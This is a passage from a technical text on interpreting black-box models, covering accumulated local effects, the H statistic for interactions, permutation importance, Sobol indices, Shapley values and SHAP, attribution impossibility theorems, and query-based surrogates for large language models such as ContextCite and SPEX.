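| Accumulated local effect | x1 + x1² − 1/3 | −0.25 | How do small changes in x1 affect the cases near this value, added up along the range? |

The conditional average falls by 1 because x2 rises with x1 in the records. The accumulated effect of x2 is x2² − 1/3. When both inputs equal x, the accumulated effects of x1 and x2 add up to x + 2x² − 2/3, which is the output minus its average. The method has therefore divided the joint change between the two inputs.

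However, the accumulated curve need not match how the output changes in any single case. The curve rises by 2 between x1 = −1 and x1 = 1, but raising x1 over the same range in the case (−1, −1) lowers the output by 2. The steps along the curve come from different cases, each with its own x2. The method can also hide interactions, as partial dependence does. If the inputs are independent and average zero, the accumulated effect of x2 is flat too.

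Apley tested the method on neural networks with ten hidden units. He generated 50 data sets of 200 cases from the function x1 + x2² plus noise, with x1 and x2 almost equal, and trained a network on each. The accumulated effects were close to the true ones every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be very useful. As in Chang and Chang's experiments, accuracy was measured against the function that generated the data. The partial dependence curves still averaged the networks' outputs correctly, so an auditor who wants to know how a network treats unusual applicants might prefer them.

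Accumulated effects also need fewer queries than partial dependence curves. For the 30,162 people in Apley's largest example, which uses US census data, a partial dependence curve with 50 points would need about 1.5 million queries. An accumulated effect needs 60,324, regardless of the number of intervals. The analyst still has to choose that number. Wide intervals move cases further from their recorded values, while narrow ones contain fewer cases and give noisier averages. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), which draws these curves for a model of survival times, uses 20 intervals.

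The choice of curve also affects importance scores. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) bases its score on accumulated effects because scores from marginal and conditional sampling often differ drastically when inputs are highly correlated.

### Measuring interactions with the H statistic

An analyst can also plot partial dependence for two inputs at once, as a surface. Friedman did this for a model that predicts the titanium content of garnets from their other properties. Gallium and zirconium each hardly affected the prediction when the other was at its lowest concentration, but had more effect as the other's concentration increased. With 30 inputs there are 435 such surfaces, so it helps to know which pairs interact before plotting them.

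Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, introduced the H statistic for this purpose:

H² = Σ (F12 − F1 − F2)² / Σ F12²

F12 is the partial dependence on both inputs, and F1 and F2 are the curves for each input alone, each shifted so that its average is zero. The sums run over the recorded cases. If the inputs don't interact, F12 equals F1 + F2 and H is zero. For the test function on its four input combinations, F12 equals f, F1 equals x1 and F2 is zero, so H² = 16/20 = 0.8. This equals the share of the variation left unexplained by the best surrogate without interactions.

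H can rank interactions misleadingly because it compares each interaction only with the joint effect of the same two inputs. If the function also contained the term 0.001·x3·x4, H would be 1 for x3 and x4 but only 0.89 for x1 and x2, although the new term barely changes the output. H also depends on the size of the inputs' separate effects. Replacing x1 with 10·x1 in the first term of the test function leaves the interaction unchanged but lowers H² from 0.8 to 0.04. *REPID* (2022) also warns that the pair with the highest H doesn't necessarily have the strongest interaction.

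*Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found this problem in a random forest, where H was high for interactions among inputs that were pure noise. Leaving out the denominator removed most of them. Friedman and Popescu had suggested a similar correction for analysts who care only about influential interactions: dividing by the variation of the model's whole output.

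Correlated inputs can make H miss a real interaction or show one that doesn't exist. If the records contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the test function's outputs are 3 and 1, or 1 and −1 after centring. F1 matches these two values exactly, so H is zero despite the interaction. In the random forest study, H without its denominator showed a moderate interaction between two correlated inputs that didn't interact in the data. H can also exceed 1, as *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) correctly states, although *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes it as standardised between 0 and 1. For example, H is 3 for the function x1·(1 − 0.9·x2²) with equal numbers of records at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1).

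Even a correctly measured interaction may exist only in the model. If x1 and x2 are almost equal in the training data, x1² and x1·x2 are almost equal too, so a network can learn either one. Friedman and Popescu call an interaction spurious when the model contains it but the real relationship doesn't.

There is also no agreed threshold for a high H. To estimate how large H could be by chance, Friedman and Popescu repeatedly generate data without interactions, retrain the model on them and recompute H. But retraining requires the training data and the original training procedure, so an analyst can't do this for a vendor's network that they can only query.

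### Regional curves and uncertainty

H measures the strength of an interaction but not its form. Drawing separate curves for different groups of cases can show the form. If the analyst splits the test function's cases by the sign of x1, the partial dependence curve for x2 has a slope of +2 in one group and −2 in the other. *REPID* and *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* develop methods for finding suitable groups automatically. Like CLIME's constraints, the groups make a simple description accurate by limiting where it applies.

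Curves also need some indication of their uncertainty. Molnar and colleagues point out that many explanation methods don't provide one. For a fixed network, the uncertainty comes mainly from the choice of cases to average. At x1 = 1, half of the test function's outputs are 3 and half are −1, so the average of 100 randomly chosen cases has a standard error of 0.2. Individual curves show the spread of outputs directly.

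An analyst who wants to learn about borrowers or wines, rather than about one network, also faces uncertainty from the network itself, because different training data would have produced a different one. Apley's 50 retrained networks give an idea of this variation. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* warns that even on the same data, several models can be equally accurate and still work in completely different ways. A narrow band around one model's curve doesn't include this uncertainty, so it is worth drawing the curve for several good models.

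### Reading the curves causally

All these curves are causal only in the sense that the analyst changes an input and the network's output changes as a result. The bank's income curve shows how the estimate changes when the income entered on the application form changes, but not whether earning more would make an applicant more likely to repay.

Partial dependence can answer the second question under additional assumptions. *Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* gives a standard formula for estimating the effect of an intervention from records alone. Written for averages, the expected outcome after setting x1 to v is

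Σ E[y | x1 = v, c]·P(c)

The sum runs over all combinations c of the other variables, and P(c) is how common each combination is. Partial dependence is the same sum with the network's output f(v, c) in place of the true average outcome. The two agree if the network predicts these averages correctly and the other inputs meet the back-door conditions, which *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* sets out. None of the other inputs may be an effect of x1, and together they must block every path that could relate x1 to the outcome through a common cause.

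The earlier weather model fails the second condition, because today's weather affects both the wet ground and tomorrow's weather but isn't an input. Querying the network can't reveal this, because the missing cause isn't in it. According to *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, an analyst who knows the causal structure can use it to work out which variables to adjust for.

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, show what can go wrong with a simulation of parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salaries S:

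- F = 2·P³ + noise
- S = F − P² + noise

Higher parental income lowers salary if funding stays the same, but it also raises funding, so its total effect on salary is positive over most of the range. Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest to predict salary from parental income and funding. Its partial dependence curve for income rose, although the true effect at constant funding is negative. A likely reason is that income and funding are so closely related in the data that the forest could partly use one in place of the other.

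Even for a perfect model, partial dependence shows only the effect of income at constant funding, because it leaves the other inputs unchanged. To show the total effect, Loftus and colleagues add a causal model of the inputs. When they change income, they use this model to adjust funding to match before querying the predictor. If the causal model is right, the result shows how the prediction would respond to a real change in income. The analyst has to get the causal model from other evidence, because the network gives a prediction for any combination of income and funding, including those that could never occur.

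## Scores that divide the output among the inputs

A network with 30 inputs has 30 curves, and an analyst who wants to know which to look at first needs one number for each input. The simplest such number is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. The analyst shuffles one input among the recorded cases, so that each applicant gets some other applicant's income, and measures how much the network's error grows:

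VIⱼ = (1/n) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with input j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here yᵢ is the true outcome and L is the loss. An analyst who doesn't know the outcomes can use the network's original outputs as yᵢ, and the score then measures how much the outputs change.

For the test function with independent inputs and squared loss, shuffling flips x2 in half of the cases, and each flip changes the output by 4, so the score of x2 is 4²/2 = 8. Flipping x1 changes the output by 6 when x2 = 1 and by 2 when x2 = −1, so the score of x1 is 10. Shuffling therefore reveals the effect of x2, even though its partial dependence curve is flat.

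The score describes only the model being explained. The scikit-learn documentation page *Permutation feature importance* warns that an input could look unimportant in a poor model but be highly predictive in a better one.

Shuffling also separates input values that occur together in the records. If the records contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the test function still scores 10 for x1 and 8 for x2. A network that returns 2 + x1 gives the same outputs on both records but scores 2 and 0. The scores differ only because shuffling adds queries at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which never occur in the records.

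Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) showed in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* that shuffling an input's values to score its importance favours correlated inputs. They simulated data sets of 200 cases in which x1 and x2 had equally strong effects and were either independent or highly correlated, then trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on them. In the forests and neural networks, shuffling made both inputs look more important when they were correlated, although their effects on the outcome had not changed. Linear models did not have this problem, because an input's expected score in a linear model depends only on its coefficient and spread.

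To find the cause, they trained 100 small networks on data in which x2 was correlated with x1 but had no effect of its own. Predictions differed between networks much more away from the data than near it. Shuffling creates inputs away from the data, and the networks' erratic outputs there add to the importance score.

Their remedy is to keep the queries near the data or to train another model. The analyst can redraw an input from its distribution given the other inputs, delete it and retrain, or shuffle it and retrain. In the simulations, these alternatives ranked the inputs in the same order, apart from random variation. The choice of method also mattered on real data. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs, temperature looked important after ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when the forest was retrained.

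But a client can't retrain a vendor's network, and retraining doesn't measure how much the existing network depends on an input. If x1 and x2 are always equal, a model retrained without one of them loses no accuracy, so both score zero even if the existing network depends heavily on one. Hooker and colleagues therefore suggest also removing or shuffling such inputs in pairs before retraining.

### Dividing the variance

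Permutation importance counts the interaction in the test function twice, once for each input. Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) keeps it separate by writing the network as a sum:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

f₀ is the average output. With independent inputs, fⱼ is the partial dependence curve of input j, shifted to average zero, and fⱼₖ is what remains of the surface for two inputs after subtracting f₀ and their curves. The sum continues up to a term that contains all the inputs, while the additive surrogates described earlier stop at pairs.

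If the inputs are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f. Each term's share of that variance is its Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For the test function, the variance is 5:

| Term | Formula | Variance | Sobol index |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| x1 alone | x1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| x2 alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 2·x1·x2 | 4 | 0.8 |

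An input's total index is the sum of every term that contains it, which is 1.0 for x1 and 0.8 for x2. Analysts can estimate it from pairs of queries that differ only in that input, as half the average squared difference in output divided by the output variance. Permutation importance with squared loss uses the same differences, so halving its values of 10 and 8 and dividing by the variance of 5 also gives 1.0 and 0.8.

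With thirty inputs, the sum has 4,060 terms for groups of three alone. *Meta-ANOVA* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses queries to discard many of them before fitting a surrogate. The method changes one input slightly and measures the slope of the output. If the slope doesn't depend on the other inputs, that input interacts with none of them, and every term that combines it with another input can be dropped. Otherwise the method repeats the test for pairs. In the test function, the slope for x2 is 2·x1, which varies, so x2 moves on to the test for pairs. The slope changes with x1 at a constant rate of 2, so no other input can interact with x1 and x2 jointly. Even if there were 28 further inputs, all the larger terms containing this pair would be dropped.

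This division can fail when inputs are correlated. If x1 and x2 are always equal, knowing either one determines the output. Each input therefore explains all of the variance by itself, so its individual index is 1, but none of it once the other is known, so its total index is 0. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Owen and Prieur (2017) applied the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to sensitivity analysis. This rule gives each of the two identical inputs half of the variance. When the inputs are independent, it gives x1 a share of 0.6 and x2 a share of 0.4, because it splits the interaction equally between them.

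### Shapley values and SHAP

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published this rule in 1953 for players who earn a payoff together. If v(S) is what a group S can earn on its own, a player's Shapley value is the increase in v(S) when that player joins S, averaged over all the orders in which the players could join.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a method for explaining single predictions on this idea and named it SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). The inputs are the players, and v(S) is the expected output when the analyst knows only the inputs in S. Input j gets the attribution

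φⱼ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over all groups S that don't contain j. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

For the test function at (1, 1), with independent inputs, v is 0 when neither input is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 0 when only x2 is known and 3 when both are. If x1 is added first, it raises v by 1 and x2 then raises it by 2. If x2 is added first, it leaves v unchanged and x1 then raises it by 3. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of (1 + 3)/2 = 2 for x1 and (2 + 0)/2 = 1 for x2. They add up to 3, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

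Each input gets its own effect plus half of the interaction, so the attributions don't show the interaction separately. The function 2·x1 + x2 has no interaction but gets the same attributions at (1, 1), even though flipping x2 there lowers its output by 2 and the test function's output by 4. At (1, −1), the test function's attribution for x1 is zero because x1's own effect of 1 and its half of the interaction, −1, cancel out. Yet flipping x1 there would raise the test function's output from −1 to 1.

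For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee give an input's attribution as its weight times its value minus its average, with the subtraction done first. The attribution therefore differs from the slope, which is the weight alone. An applicant with exactly average income gets an attribution of zero for income, even if income has the largest weight.

The main argument for Shapley values is a proof that they are unique. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations of the form

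g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φⱼ·z′ⱼ

where z′ⱼ is 1 if input j is present and 0 if it is absent. They require three properties:

- Local accuracy: the attributions and φ₀ add up exactly to the prediction.
- Missingness: an input that is absent from the case gets zero.
- Consistency: if the network changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall.

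Only Shapley values have all three properties. Game theory derives the same values from other axioms. Players who always contribute equally must get equal shares (symmetry), a player who never adds anything must get zero (dummy), and when two games are added together, each player's share must be the sum of its shares in the two games (additivity). *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* points out that the payoff can be divided differently if one of these axioms is dropped. The proof therefore justifies using Shapley values only to the extent that every axiom is persuasive.

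### KernelSHAP as a surrogate

The function g has the same form as the weighted sum that LIME fits. Lundberg and Lee proved that weighted least squares returns the Shapley values if each combination has the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k)·k·(M − k)]

where k is the number of inputs present and C(M, k) is the number of combinations of that size. They call this method KernelSHAP.

The weight is infinite when no inputs or all inputs are present, so the surrogate must exactly match the average output in the first case and the prediction in the second. For the test function at (1, 1), this gives φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 3. The other two combinations have equal weights, so the fit minimises (1 − φ₁)² + (0 − φ₂)² under this constraint, and the solution is again φ₁ = 2 and φ₂ = 1. The surrogate is too high by 1 for both of these combinations.

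With ten inputs, a combination with only one input present or only one absent has 70 times the weight of a combination with five present. LIME's kernel gives high weight only to combinations close to the full case. Its weights don't generally produce Shapley values, so the two methods can explain the same prediction differently.

With many inputs, KernelSHAP uses only a sample of the combinations, because each combination requires several queries to average over possible values of the absent inputs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, compared such regressions with the older method of averaging over a sample of orders. Regression was much more accurate for a decision tree that used ten inputs and for one that used only 3 of 100.

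### How to fill in the absent inputs

The proof of uniqueness takes v as given, but v depends on what the analyst substitutes for the absent inputs. Different substitutions can give different Shapley values, hence the title of Sundararajan and Najmi's *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). Some methods replace absent inputs with fixed baseline values. If the baseline for (1, 1) is (−1, −1), the four values of v are 1, −1, −3 and 3, and the attributions are 2 for x1 and 0 for x2. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are 2 and 1.

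Lundberg and Lee defined v by conditional sampling, which draws the absent inputs from their distribution given the known ones. Because the conditional averages are hard to compute, they treated the inputs as independent and used marginal sampling as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to make the approximation more accurate. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that this was a mistake, because marginal sampling is itself the right definition.

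They distinguish an applicant's real income from the number in the income field. Real income and debts may influence each other or have a common cause, but the network's output depends only on the numbers entered. To find out what the income field contributes, the analyst should set that field without adjusting the others to match. This is an intervention, and the expected output is the marginal average. The conditional average is the output expected after observing the income, which also carries information about the debts.

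They illustrate the difference with a function that returns x1 and ignores x2. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they are always equal. For the case (1, 1), the values of v and the attributions are:

| Sampling | v, neither known | v, x1 known | v, x2 known | v, both known | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
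| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under conditional sampling, half of the credit goes to x2, an input that the function never uses. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the game and not to the function. In the conditional game, x2 contributes because knowing x2 reveals x1.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice between marginal and conditional sampling a catch-22. Marginal sampling relies on extrapolation, as shuffling does. Conditional sampling needs a separate distribution for every group of known inputs, and its results depend on which columns count as players. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent, and the records also contain an exact copy of x2. At (1, 1), x1's conditional attribution for the test function rises from 2 to 2.33, while x2's falls from 1 to 0.33 and the copy also gets 0.33.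 If x2 is a protected characteristic and the copy is a harmless-looking proxy, two auditors who include different columns will get different results for what is effectively the same network.

Frye and colleagues, whose work the same paper discusses, proposed using causal knowledge to average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x2 is the cause of its copy, the copy then gets zero. If the three permitted orders count equally, x1 still gets 2.33 and x2 gets 0.67. These values differ from the attributions without the copy, contrary to the paper's claim that they are the same. The paper objects that such results are sensitive to how much the analyst knows about causes.

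Researchers still debate the role of causal knowledge. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states in its full title that measuring the importance of several inputs "needs causal context". Highly correlated inputs also remain a practical difficulty, and Palar and colleagues list them among the conditions in engineering that explanation methods struggle with.

Mase, Owen and Seiler, in *Variable Importance Without Impossible Data*, reject artificial cases because they think users cannot trust an explanation that relies on them. Their alternative, cohort Shapley, averages over recorded cases that resemble the one being explained. For the function that ignores x2, it again gives both inputs equal credit. The analyst therefore avoids impossible cases but can no longer count on an unused input getting a score of zero.

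Marginal sampling guarantees an attribution of zero for an unused input, but an input with an attribution of zero may still affect the output. If the records contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the marginal attributions of the test function at (1, 1) are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, although flipping x2 alone would lower the output from 3 to −1.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is general. They ask whether an attribution can answer questions about how the network behaves near a particular case. For example, a rejected applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the estimated risk. A hospital may want to know whether its network responds to an X-ray's watermark, which it should ignore.

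The theorems apply to any method that is complete and linear. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output on a baseline, which can be the training data or a single comparison case. If the network is a sum of functions that each take one input, a linear method gives each input the attribution it would get if its function were the whole network. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorems don't cover LIME or the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output at the case being explained.

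The first assumption is that the input can vary continuously around the case, and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the question is about. The second is that the possible networks are varied enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary networks whose units replace negative sums with zero can do this at moderate size.

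A single input is enough to show why attributions fail. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the case is x = 0. The Shapley value is then f(0) minus the average output. Consider the function

f(x) = s·x − (φ/0.32)·max(0, |x| − 0.2)

Between −0.2 and 0.2, the second term is zero and the function is a straight line with slope s. Outside that range, it bends just enough to make its average −φ. Since f(0) = 0, the attribution is φ. The slope and the attribution can be any two numbers, so an analyst who sees only φ learns nothing about s. For example, the attribution can be 1 when the slope is 5, −5 or 0, and a network with four units can produce each of these functions.

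Bilodeau and colleagues prove the equivalent for any number of inputs and conclude that every rule for reading an attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of reporting a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the guaranteed probability of not reporting one that is absent. Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 for both, and always answering yes achieves a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. No method that uses the attribution can guarantee better results than these rules, which ignore it. According to the theorem, a study of cancer trials was not justified in concluding from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival.

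These are worst-case guarantees, so attributions could still work well for the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that they often don't. First, they consider simple curves of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. They show that under certain baselines, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. For 20 test cases per data set, they changed single inputs by up to 10 percent of their range and checked how well the attributions predicted the networks' responses. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance almost everywhere. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, where each input was a single pixel, every method performed close to chance.

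The trouble comes partly from using the method to answer the wrong question. Janzing and colleagues want to explain why an output differs from the average, and in the example with one input, φ is exactly that difference. It misleads only when someone reads it as advice on what to change. The theorem also assumes that the analyst has attributions for only one case. With attributions for a second applicant whose income is slightly higher, the analyst could compare the two totals and recover the change in the output, but querying the network twice would be more direct.

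Querying the network directly is the remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose. The analyst first states the question precisely and then chooses queries that answer it. To check whether an input matters within a distance δ of its present value, the analyst queries n random values in that range and looks for a change. If the output can't change faster than L per unit of input, an effect of size ε shows up with probability

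1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

and an input without any effect never raises a false alarm. For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a probability of 92 percent. The number grows exponentially when several inputs can change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten inputs need roughly 20,000 queries for a probability above 90 percent. Their own SHAP values for tabular data combined 500 sampled groups of inputs with 100 sampled cases, or about 50,000 queries for each explanation. The weak point of the remedy is L, which the analyst has to assume because no finite number of queries can establish it.

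### Scores for groups and pairs

A later version of *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is worse than Bilodeau and colleagues suggest. Their theorem concerns fairly flexible networks, while *Sum-of-Parts* proves that ordinary attributions fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It therefore scores groups of inputs. At (1, 1), for instance, the pair x1 and x2 would get a joint score of 3, with no need to split the interaction between them. *Sum-of-Parts* also states that the earlier work does not clearly suggest an alternative, but this overlooks the remedy of direct queries. A network learns the groups in *Sum-of-Parts* during training, so they don't help an analyst who can only query a vendor's model.

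Interaction scores keep the individual scores and add new ones for combinations. Choi and colleagues mention two such methods, Bivariate Shapley, which draws interactions as a directed graph, and Faith-Shap, which extends the Shapley value to interactions up to a chosen size. Faith-Shap in effect adds products to the regression in KernelSHAP. With pairs included, the surrogate for the test function at (1, 1) is

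g(z′) = z′1 + 2·z′1·z′2

so x1 scores 1, x2 scores 0 and the pair scores 2. This surrogate matches all four values of v. At (1, −1), the three scores are 1, 0 and −2, which shows that x1 does affect the output there, even though its ordinary attribution is zero.

However, these scores still depend on how the analyst fills in the absent inputs. If the records contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the pair's score at (1, 1) is 4 with marginal sampling and −1 with conditional sampling. The impossibility theorem also applies to interaction scores, because the function with slope s and attribution φ has only one input. It therefore has no interactions, and its only score is still φ.

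## Surrogates for large language models

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program picks one and adds it to the text. Companies often let outsiders use their most capable models only by querying them through an API, an interface that takes a prompt over the internet and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

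The steps of choosing inputs, querying, fitting and checking still apply, but the analyst first has to decide what counts as an input. The analyst can write a template, such as a description of a patient, and vary the facts in it, or take an existing prompt and delete parts of it, as LIME does with words.

The analyst also has to turn each response into a number. For a yes-or-no question, a common choice is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1, the log-odds are ln 8, or about 2.1. For a longer response, the analyst can measure the probability of the original response given the changed prompt. If the API returns only text, the analyst can generate a new response and measure how similar it is to the original.

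Queries also cost time and money, and the same prompt can produce different responses.

### Regressions on simulated patients

In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from 2023 and 2024. They chose 20 known risk factors for cardiovascular disease and generated 20,000 simulated patients, drawing each factor independently. Each prompt followed a template that described one patient in a sentence and asked for the ten-year risk of disease, with only a percentage as the answer. They collected ten answers per patient from each model, or 600,000 in total. GPT-4 typically took about a second per answer, so its 200,000 answers would take more than two days if requested one after another.

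They then fitted a linear regression to each model's answers. The coefficients give the change in estimated risk in percentage points:

| Change in the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One more year of age | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Male instead of female | 6.24 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Diabetes | 14.56 | 8.34 | 4.90 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 12.36 | 4.96 | 5.34 |
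| Current smoker instead of non-smoker | 5.42 | 6.06 | 2.56 |
| Waist-hip ratio higher by 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.39 | −0.03 |
| Uric acid higher by 1 mg/dL | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Gemini's coefficients for waist-hip ratio and uric acid are negative, although both measures are associated with higher risk. Han and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have learned something wrong. But the evidence is weak, since both effects are tiny and the one for waist-hip ratio is not statistically significant. The uric acid effect is significant, but the regression treats the ten answers for each patient as separate data points. If those ten answers were identical, the correct confidence interval would be about three times as wide and would include zero.

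The regressions had R² values from 0.683 to 0.876 on the simulated patients, who were unusually ill. Each patient had a 50 percent chance of having each of five conditions (diabetes, high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats, atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease), so only one in 32 had none. In UK Biobank, a large health study, atrial fibrillation and chronic kidney disease each affected only about 1 percent of participants. For a healthy 40-year-old woman with typical laboratory values, the formula for GPT-4 gives a risk of roughly −10 percent, which is impossible, like the negative waiting time in Barton's queue.

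Han and colleagues also applied the formulas to 357,113 people in UK Biobank. On a measure of how well a model ranks people by risk (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), the GPT-4 formula scored 0.736 and a standard clinical equation scored 0.727. They argue that this supports the explanation, because a formula that predicted poorly would be a failed approximation of the language model. But the result shows the formula's accuracy, not its fidelity to the language model, since a formula that perfectly copied a badly mistaken model would also predict poorly. The measure depends only on the ranking, so negative risks don't lower the score.

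The models' direct answers tended to cluster at certain values, while the formulas gave smoother estimates. Han and colleagues consider this smoothness an advantage. It may help predict risk, but it makes the formulas incomplete as explanations of the models, because they leave out the clustering.

A second experiment provides stronger evidence of outdated beliefs. Han and colleagues asked the models to estimate the glomerular filtration rate, which measures how well the kidneys filter blood, for 20,000 simulated patients described as White or Black. Doctors estimate this rate from age, sex and the level of creatinine in the blood. A 2009 equation also raised the result by 15.9 percent for Black patients, but medical societies have since abandoned this adjustment as scientifically unfounded. Han and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form to each model's answers. With everything else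 equal, the estimates for Black patients were higher by 15.3 percent for GPT-4, 22.7 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The formulas fitted well (R² from 0.840 to 0.957). Because race varied independently of the other inputs, the differences must come from the word "White" or "Black" in the prompt. An estimate that is too high can hide kidney disease and delay its diagnosis.

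### Deleting parts of a prompt

A template suits a question that the analyst has in advance, such as whether race affects an estimate. To explain one particular response, the analyst can delete parts of the prompt that produced it. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed this approach for prompts that contain a question and a long context, such as a news article. It works as follows:

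1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sources, with every selection equally likely.
3. Give the model the shortened context and compute the probability p of the original response. The model doesn't need to write a new one.
4. Convert p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a weighted sum can take any value while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.
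5. After enough repetitions, fit a weighted sum with the lasso, which LIME also uses. Each non-zero weight is the score of one source.

In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Thirty-two queries were enough to fit the surrogate. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 data points, but the lasso can if only a few weights matter. Here two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

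The scores show which sentences led to the response, not which ones support it. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, that sentence should get a high score even though it doesn't support the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also use the scores to shorten contexts before asking the model again and to find text that an attacker planted to control the response.

Every deletion pattern has equal weight, as in LIME with an extremely wide kernel, so each score measures a sentence's average effect across heavily shortened contexts. Suppose two sentences both contain the answer, and the log-odds are 4 if at least one is present and −4 if both are missing. As with the two positive words in the earlier film review, a method that deletes one sentence at a time scores both at zero. The weighted sum is −2 + 4·v1 + 4·v2, where v1 and v2 are 1 if the sentence is present and 0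 otherwise. Each sentence therefore scores 4, which shows that both matter. But the weighted sum predicts that deleting one would lower the log-odds from 6 to 2, when they would stay at 4.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports that linear surrogates often predict the effects of deletions well. The paper measures this with rank correlation, which tests whether the surrogate ranks deletions correctly by effect, not whether it predicts the size of each effect accurately.

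Deleting sources one at a time takes a query for each source, which requires a lot of compute when the context is long. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the compute by using a smaller model to select the sources to test on the large one. The balance between speed and accuracy depends on the size of the small model and the share of sources it retains.

### Interactions between parts of a prompt

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which hides the double negative. Masking "never" alone turns the review from positive to negative. Methods that score interactions, such as Faith-Shap, have to consider every combination up to a chosen size, and a text with 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs. Existing tests of such methods used at most about 20 inputs.

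SPEX codes each part of the prompt as +1 or −1, depending on whether it is present or masked, and writes the output as a sum of products of these codes. This is a Fourier transform. The test function is already in this form, with a coefficient of 1 for x1, 2 for x1·x2, and 0 for the constant and x2. SPEX assumes that most coefficients are close to zero, and finds the others in this way:

1. Query a structured set of masks that confounds many terms with one another, like a fractional factorial design. Each of three such sets divides the terms into 256 groups and reveals only the sum of each group. If few terms matter, many groups contain just one large term.
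2. Repeat the queries with certain parts switched, so that present parts become masked and masked parts become present. A term changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its parts. In the test function, switching x1 reverses both terms, but switching x2 reverses only x1·x2, so the sign changes identify the term.
3. Choose the switches according to an error-correcting code, which can identify a term even if noise corrupts some of the signs.
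4. Use the identified terms to help separate the remaining groups, and build the surrogate from all the terms found.

With the settings that Kang and colleagues used, SPEX takes about 3,840·log₂(n) queries for n parts, or about 38,000 for 1,000 words. That is far fewer than the number of pairs, and SPEX can also find interactions among more than two parts. But for the 98 sentences in the Antarctica example, it needs about 25,000 queries, while ContextCite used 32. SPEX is therefore better suited to models that the analyst can run locally than to a commercial API.

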